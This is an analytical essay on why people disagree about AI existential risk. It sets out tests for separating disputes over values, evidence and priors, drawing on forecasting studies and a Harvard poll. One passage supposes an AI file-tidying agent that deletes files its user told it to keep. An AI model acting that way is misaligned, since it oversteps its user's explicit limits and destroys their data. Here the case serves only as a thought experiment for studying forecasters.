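Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the disagreement to older ideas about technology. They think people differ over whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead to make predictions, and what path technology follows. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output, and he later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini regard these disagreements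 as philosophical, not technical. The disagreement about technology's path is less clearly philosophical, since people can count how many exponential trends continued and how many levelled off.

The main objection to talk of worldviews is that it can excuse a view from criticism. If every part of a view supports every other part, a defender can answer any objection by saying that the critic took a claim out of context. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to doing this when they defend their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Alexander objected that evolution didn't design humans to be the best possible forecasters, and they answer that he ignored their premise that human ability comes from tools, not biology. This is a fair reply to Alexander, but the prediction means the same thing in either worldview, and a forecasting contest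 can test it.

They also write that people shouldn't adopt their view because a new model disappoints, or abandon it because of a breakthrough. Their reason is that they predict slow effects on society even if AI's abilities improve quickly, so evidence about adoption should still count. According to Todd, most forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. That counts slightly against slow adoption, while the lack of large effects on employment counts in its favour.

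The parts of a worldview may also be easy to separate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their arguments about the economy and their arguments about safety hardly overlap, so a person can coherently accept one set without the other, although they also warn that mixing their view with that of *AI 2027* risks an inconsistent hodgepodge. Erdil combines views in a different way. He gives a one-in-five chance to an explosion in AI abilities within about two years but still expects full automation to take until around 2040.

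Samuel advises picking each story apart to look for the faulty piece, as people do with an argument. Narayanan and Kapoor have been trying something similar with their opponents. They report that eight to ten moderated conversations over a year worked better than exchanging essays. They are also writing a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team about where they agree, and have joined efforts to choose indicators that might show which side is right.

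## What do they do to tests meant to separate values from evidence?

The indicators that Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team are choosing may eventually show which side is right about AI, but they won't show why the two sides expected different things. People often want to know that sooner, and several tests are meant to distinguish disputes about values from disputes about evidence. Most of these tests allow only those two answers, so a difference in priors or epistemic standards can be mistaken for a difference in either.

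| Test | If values differ | If evidence differs | If priors or standards differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share all the evidence | Probabilities match but choices differ | Probabilities converge | Probabilities may move, but a gap remains |
| Ask for forecasts conditional on future events | The forecasts match | People disagree about what will happen, or lack facts about what it would show | The gap persists whatever happens, or people update differently on the same event |
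| Have each side restate the other's case | Accurate restatement, and the dispute continues | Poor restatement, and learning the case changes minds | Accurate restatement, and the dispute continues |
| Change the stakes | Choices change, and so do probabilities if values influence them | Probabilities stay the same | Probabilities stay the same |
| Correlate risk estimates with moral or political values | A correlation | None, unless people with similar values read similar things | A correlation, if the same training or temperament shapes both |
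| Sort stated premises by type | Clashes over what is good | Clashes over facts, causes and forecasts | Clashes under almost any label |

If two people differ only in their priors, the restating test would make their dispute look like one about values, while the stakes test would make it look like one about evidence.

### Sharing the evidence

It is better to judge the first test by comparing people's probabilities than by whether they stop arguing, because people who differ only in values would give the same probability. People usually look at whether the argument stops, and if it continues after everyone has read everything, they conclude that it was about values all along. If two people differ only in their priors, the ratio between their odds will stay the same however much evidence they share. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median odds of catastrophe were 333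 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end, and public events caused part of the change.

Even when people change their estimates, the reason can be hard to identify. In March 2026, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why superintelligence threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies develop it largely unimpeded.

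| How much people had heard about the subject | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing at all.)

Part of the explanation is probably that newcomers lacked evidence and the event supplied it. But before the event, how much people had heard made no clear difference to their estimates. After everyone had listened to the same hour of argument, those who had heard less beforehand tended to give higher estimates. Perhaps the newcomers met arguments that the experts had long ago weighed against others.

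The experts' lack of movement is not very informative either. Someone who already knows an argument should give it a likelihood ratio of 1 on hearing it again, whatever their values, priors or standards. Eight of the ten experts gave the same answer both times, but the answers were bands up to 20 points wide, so some experts may have moved a little within a band. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the point that language models learn from human data and may therefore understand human goals. Their suggestion is a guess, since only two experts changed their answers.

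Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people who had just heard a talk about the danger may have felt pressure to report a higher number, although the poll was anonymous. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience's median estimate was already around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

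A second event, with an equally persuasive speaker who thinks the risk is tiny, would help show why newcomers changed their estimates. If they lowered their estimates by about as much as they had raised them after hearing Soares, they would seem to be responding to whichever case they had just heard. If their estimates hardly changed, they probably found Soares's arguments stronger. Neither result would explain the experts' responses. To learn how experienced people weigh evidence, researchers would have to show them evidence that was new to all of them.

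### Restating the other side's case

The collaboration's participants did well on this test. Flint, a sceptic, wrote that the best arguments for concern included the near-certainty that AI will far surpass people before 2100, leaving them at its mercy for a long time, but still put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 1%. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three were not.

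Restating an argument doesn't show how much weight a person gives it. A harder version of the test would ask Flint to predict how a particular opponent would respond to new findings. If Flint could predict that a certain laboratory result would raise the opponent's estimate from 30% to 35%, Flint would understand how the opponent weighs evidence as well as what the opponent believes. Two people could pass this harder test and still disagree, because predicting how someone reasons doesn't require sharing their values or standards.

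### Flint and Riley

Conditional forecasts are more useful because they separate people's starting views from how they would update. Rosenberg and colleagues report forecasts from Flint and a concerned participant, Riley, on the METR question, which is whether evaluators will find dangerous abilities in leading models by the end of 2030. The researchers chose these two because the answer would be about as informative to each of them as to the median member of their group.

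| | Flint (sceptic) | Riley (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | 1.10% | 30% |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 1% | 55% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 1.30% | 35% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 1.10% | 23.89% |
| Likelihood ratio of a finding | 1.18 | 1.26 |
| Likelihood ratio of no finding | 0.998 | 0.73 |

The likelihood ratios in the last two rows follow from the other figures. Flint's odds of catastrophe are 0.011/0.989, or 0.01112, before the finding and 0.013/0.987, or 0.01317, after it. Dividing the second by the first gives 1.18. Riley's odds rise from 0.30/0.70, or 0.429, to 0.35/0.65, or 0.538, a ratio of 1.26.

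Flint and Riley therefore nearly agree on what the finding would show. If they swapped likelihood ratios but kept their priors, Flint would end up at 1.38% instead of 1.30%, and Riley at 33.7% instead of 35%. Their priors differ 27-fold, so almost all of their disagreement on this question after a finding would come from the priors.

They seem to disagree more about what it would show if evaluators found nothing. Riley would become noticeably less worried, while Flint's estimate would hardly change. But this follows mostly from their different expectations. Flint is already 99% sure that there will be no finding, so learning that there was none tells Flint almost nothing. If Flint gave the finding Riley's 55% chance and kept the ratio of 1.18, the absence of a finding would have a ratio of 0.78, close to Riley's 0.73. (The researchers calculated the forecasts for no finding from the other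 answers, so neither person stated this view directly.)

The calculation places the gap in the prior but doesn't show what produced that prior. Flint may have seen many confident predictions fail, which would make the low number a summary of old evidence. Flint may also have chosen a different reference class, or may simply find it unpleasant to think about extinction. Any of these would give the same numbers in the table. Flint's written explanation is more helpful. According to Flint, extinction requires "a complex causal chain of events", with some of the worst possible outcomes at every step. Riley thought an AI would very probably not consider human existence optimal unless people aimed it at a narrow and delicate target. These remarks suggest that the two started from opposite defaults, although people's explanations of their own estimates are not always right.

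If alignment researchers halved their own risk estimates, Riley would go from 30% to 15%, a likelihood ratio of 0.41. Claire, a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a billion, would not change her estimate, so her ratio is 1. Here the method does detect a disagreement about how to read the evidence, but it doesn't show whether Claire has a factual belief about those researchers' judgment or a general rule against relying on people like them.

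Small differences between ratios also deserve little trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code for the project, *adversarial-collab*, include a warning that participants changed their overall estimates during the study, so one person may have different starting figures for different questions. If Flint's starting figure was really 1.2%, the ratio for a finding falls from 1.18 to 1.08. Rosenberg and colleagues discarded thirteen forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they were logically incoherent.

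Participants could also interpret the questions in two ways. Suppose the American government passes strict AI rules. The rules might make people safer, but their passage might also suggest that AI had become frightening. Someone asked for the risk "if the rules pass" could consider only the effect of the rules, or could also consider what their passage suggests about the world. The researchers think most participants did the second, which is what a likelihood ratio requires.

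Researchers can improve the test by asking each participant, before any result arrives, how likely the finding would be if a catastrophe is coming and how likely if not. Riley's numbers imply 64% and 51%, and Flint's imply 1.18% and 1.00%. If evaluators then announced the finding and Flint's estimate stayed at 1.10%, Flint would have to explain what had changed. There might be a good explanation. James, another sceptic, pointed out that the abilities might exist only in a very weak form that barely met the definition.

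Rival researchers in other fields already commit to tests in advance. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025) used two preregistered studies with a total of 6,181 participants to test competing hypotheses about whether political ideology is related to how well people update on evidence. Preregistration prevents people from reinterpreting a result after they see it. It can't show that the likelihood ratios they wrote down were free of wishful thinking, and it does nothing about their priors.

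The ratios people write down may also be poor predictions of how they will change their estimates. The concerned participants had often expected new AI policies to make little difference, but one of them went from 60% to 30% during the project, partly because the public had begun to take the danger seriously. That drop implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.29, much further from 1 than any of Riley's.

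### Changing the stakes

If a person's values influence their probabilities, raising the stakes should change the probabilities even when the evidence stays the same. Researchers can't easily test this with human extinction, because everyone already knows how bad it would be, but they could use a smaller case. Suppose forecasters read about an AI agent that tidies files and estimate the chance that it will delete a file its user told it to keep. Some forecasters learn that the file is a canteen menu, and others that it is a hospital's only copy of its patient records. The agent can't see what is in the file, so the probability should be the same in both cases.

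It is better to vary the evidence too. Half of each group could also learn that the agent deleted several protected files last month. Three forecasters who saw every version, spaced far enough apart to forget their earlier answers, might respond like this:

| | Menu, no past deletions | Hospital, no past deletions | Menu, past deletions | Hospital, past deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
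| Tom | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Lena | 1% | 1% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

Tom, Priya and Lena all treat the past deletions as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6. Tom also treats the importance of the file as evidence, with a ratio of 2.25, although it has no bearing on what the agent will do. His values are affecting his probabilities, and dividing his odds by 2.25 would remove that effect. Priya and Lena keep the stakes out of their estimates, and they differ only because Lena's prior is much lower.

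This design would catch Tom but would not explain Lena, who may have worked with hundreds of such agents, or may have liked computers since childhood and still trust them out of habit. If a preference shaped her prior years ago, it would lower every number in her row equally, so changing the stakes today would not reveal it. A person might also keep stakes out of a five-minute exercise about files but not out of their thinking about their children's future.

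### Correlating estimates with values

Researchers could instead test whether people with certain moral or political views give higher estimates of AI risk. A correlation would suggest that values influence the estimates, but differences in standards of evidence can produce the same correlation even if values have no influence.

Suppose that 500 people distrust long theoretical arguments and put the risk at 0.1%, while another 500 trust them and put it at 20%. Suppose that 70% of the first group and 30% of the second oppose government regulation, and the rest support it. Within each group, opponents and supporters give the same estimate, but across both groups the opponents average 6% and the supporters 14%. A researcher who compared only these averages might conclude that dislike of regulation makes people play down the risk.

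Researchers can fix this by measuring people's attitudes to theory separately, using subjects unrelated to AI, and comparing people who share the same attitude. If the correlation with politics disappears, standards of evidence probably account for it. But those standards may themselves have a political origin. Someone who dislikes regulation, for example, may have learned to distrust theoretical warnings because governments use them to justify rules.

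The same difficulty affects correlations between people's jobs and their views. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions about AI. The industry guests may know more about how companies control their systems, may have chosen their careers because they were optimistic, or may have money at stake.

A questionnaire must also measure something that varies. Before the Harvard event, 93% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 43% put the risk itself below 40%. Because nearly everyone gave the same answer about priorities, that answer can't explain much of the difference in their probability estimates.

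### Sorting premises by type

None of the five types into which Koçak and colleagues sort premises is for epistemic standards. Their language models therefore had to put LeCun and Yampolskiy's dispute about countermeasures under facts, and they gave Andreessen's argument on the same podcast a wider range of labels:

- He said that claims without testable hypotheses or predictive models are religious speculation, not science. The models labelled this definitional.
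- He said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, which they labelled evaluative.
- He left unstated the premise that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim. They supplied it and labelled it factual.

The first two are epistemic standards, and the third expresses a low prior. When the models compared Andreessen with Yudkowsky, they found two root disagreements. One was over whether arguments for existential risk have testable content, which was classified under facts. The other was over whether those arguments contradict themselves, which was classified under causes. Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof appeared in none of the clashes. A clash requires an incompatible claim from each speaker, and Yudkowsky's argument contained no rival standard of proof. The count can therefore omit a standard that only one side mentions, even if that standard keeps that side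 from being persuaded.

The researchers noticed the problem, commenting that the two men's dispute is partly about "what kind of claim is admissible as evidence". The models sometimes produced labels the scheme did not allow, such as "epistemic" and "epistemological", and the researchers reassigned these cases by hand. Under their rule, disputes about whether evidence, methods or probability estimates are valid grounds for belief count as evaluative. A dispute between the chemist Lee Cronin and Nick Bostrom about the validity of assigning probabilities was therefore in the same category as disputes about whether outcomes are good or bad. A clash between two analogies for how AI behaves was classified under causes.

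They reassigned only eleven disagreements, far too few to affect the totals. A more important number is how many of the 12,761 root disagreements about existential risk received a permitted label but would belong in a category for epistemic standards and reference classes, and nobody has counted those. The paper's supplement prints two comparisons on existential risk in full, which together contain five root disagreements. Two of the five, both currently labelled factual, would arguably move to that category. The researchers chose these comparisons as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the rest would move.

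An invented example shows how much could change. Suppose half of the factual, evaluative and definitional roots belonged in the new category, along with a tenth of the causal ones:

| Type of root disagreement | Published share | Share in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 36.1% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 2.0% |
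| Epistemic standards and reference classes | no category | 21.1% |

These numbers would strengthen the finding that people disagree little about values, because some disputes now counted as being about values are really about evidence. They would also give less reason to hope that more data will settle most of the dispute.

The new category could also change which disagreements count as roots. In the comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy, the models found seven clashes. One root was whether AI will advance gradually, and four other clashes depended on it. If LeCun expects gradual progress because he compares AI with earlier technologies, then all five would trace back to his choice of reference class.

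Changing the categories has already changed the study's results once. In an earlier version, Koçak and colleagues sorted premises into four types: definitional, factual, causal and moral. That version had no separate category for forecasts, which now account for about a quarter of the root disagreements over existential risk.

Better labels would still describe only what people say. Classifying Andreessen's demand for proof as an epistemic standard would not show whether he applies it because it has served him well or because he invests in AI companies.

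### Trying a standard on other subjects

A test of whether sceptics also distrust long theoretical arguments on other subjects works best if it includes some with welcome conclusions, such as that new drugs will cure most diseases. If sceptics distrust only the arguments with unwelcome conclusions, their distrust probably reflects a preference rather than a standard of evidence.

The 2022 forecasting tournament allows a rough version of this check. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every source of extinction in the tournament, including nuclear and biological weapons, but the gap was much wider for AI. This suggests that the two groups differ partly in how they judge extreme risks in general and partly in something specific to AI. This is only weak evidence, because the tournament had different experts for different subjects.

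People can apply a standard consistently and still hold it because of their values. Someone who finds all talk of disaster distasteful, for example, may reject every alarming argument. Inconsistency can also have causes other than bias. A chemist can reasonably trust a ten-step argument about molecules and distrust a ten-step argument about societies, because chemists have tested each kind of step in the first argument thousands of times.

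Researchers can also test a standard of evidence against warnings whose outcomes are known. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued, largely from laboratory chemistry, that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. About a decade later, scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Anyone who gave the theory no weight until they saw the damage would have recognized the danger years late. The Y2K warnings are harder to judge, because programmers spent years fixing the fault before the date arrived.

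Ideally, participants would judge such warnings without knowing how they turned out. Suppose they read 40 obscure warnings, disguised to make them hard to look up, of which ten came true. Someone who gave each warning a 5% chance should have expected two to come true, and someone who gave each a 40% chance should have expected 16, so both would have reason to adjust their estimates.

This works for warnings in general, but less well for warnings of human extinction. Every past warning that humanity was about to die out proved false, but the record would look the same even if such warnings were often right, because nobody would be left to record the correct ones. Researchers have to use smaller disasters instead, which again raises the question of which past cases resemble AI.

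### Can a third category be wrong?

A critic might object that no result could count against the third category. If two people agree after sharing evidence, the dispute was about evidence, and if they still disagree, someone can always say that they have different priors or standards.

The objection succeeds if the category is only a name for whatever disagreement the other tests leave unexplained. It also applies to the two-way division between values and evidence, whose defenders can attribute any stubborn disagreement to values people won't admit or evidence they can't put into words. A diagnosis avoids the objection only if it predicts something beyond the disagreement it explains.

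Suppose someone proposes that Flint gives a lower estimate than Riley because Flint discounts long theoretical arguments. To test this, both could read 20 such arguments about medicine, engineering and economics, half of them with cheerful conclusions, and estimate how likely each conclusion is. If the explanation is right, Flint should usually give the lower number. If neither generally tended to give lower estimates, Flint would be lower on 15 or more only about 2% of the time. If Flint were lower on only about ten, that would count heavily against the explanation. So would Flint being lower on all the alarming arguments and higher on all the cheerful ones, which would suggest a dislike of bad news.

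Other results would also count against it. If Riley showed Flint data he hadn't seen and their estimates converged, the gap was mostly about evidence. If Flint's probabilities changed with the stakes while the evidence stayed fixed, values were involved. Both causes can be present, so researchers should say in advance how much of the gap they expect each to explain.

Sometimes none of the tests will explain the disagreement. Flint might treat theory just as Riley does on other subjects, ignore the stakes, restate Riley's case perfectly and still say 1.10%. It would then be more honest to call the difference unexplained than a difference in standards.
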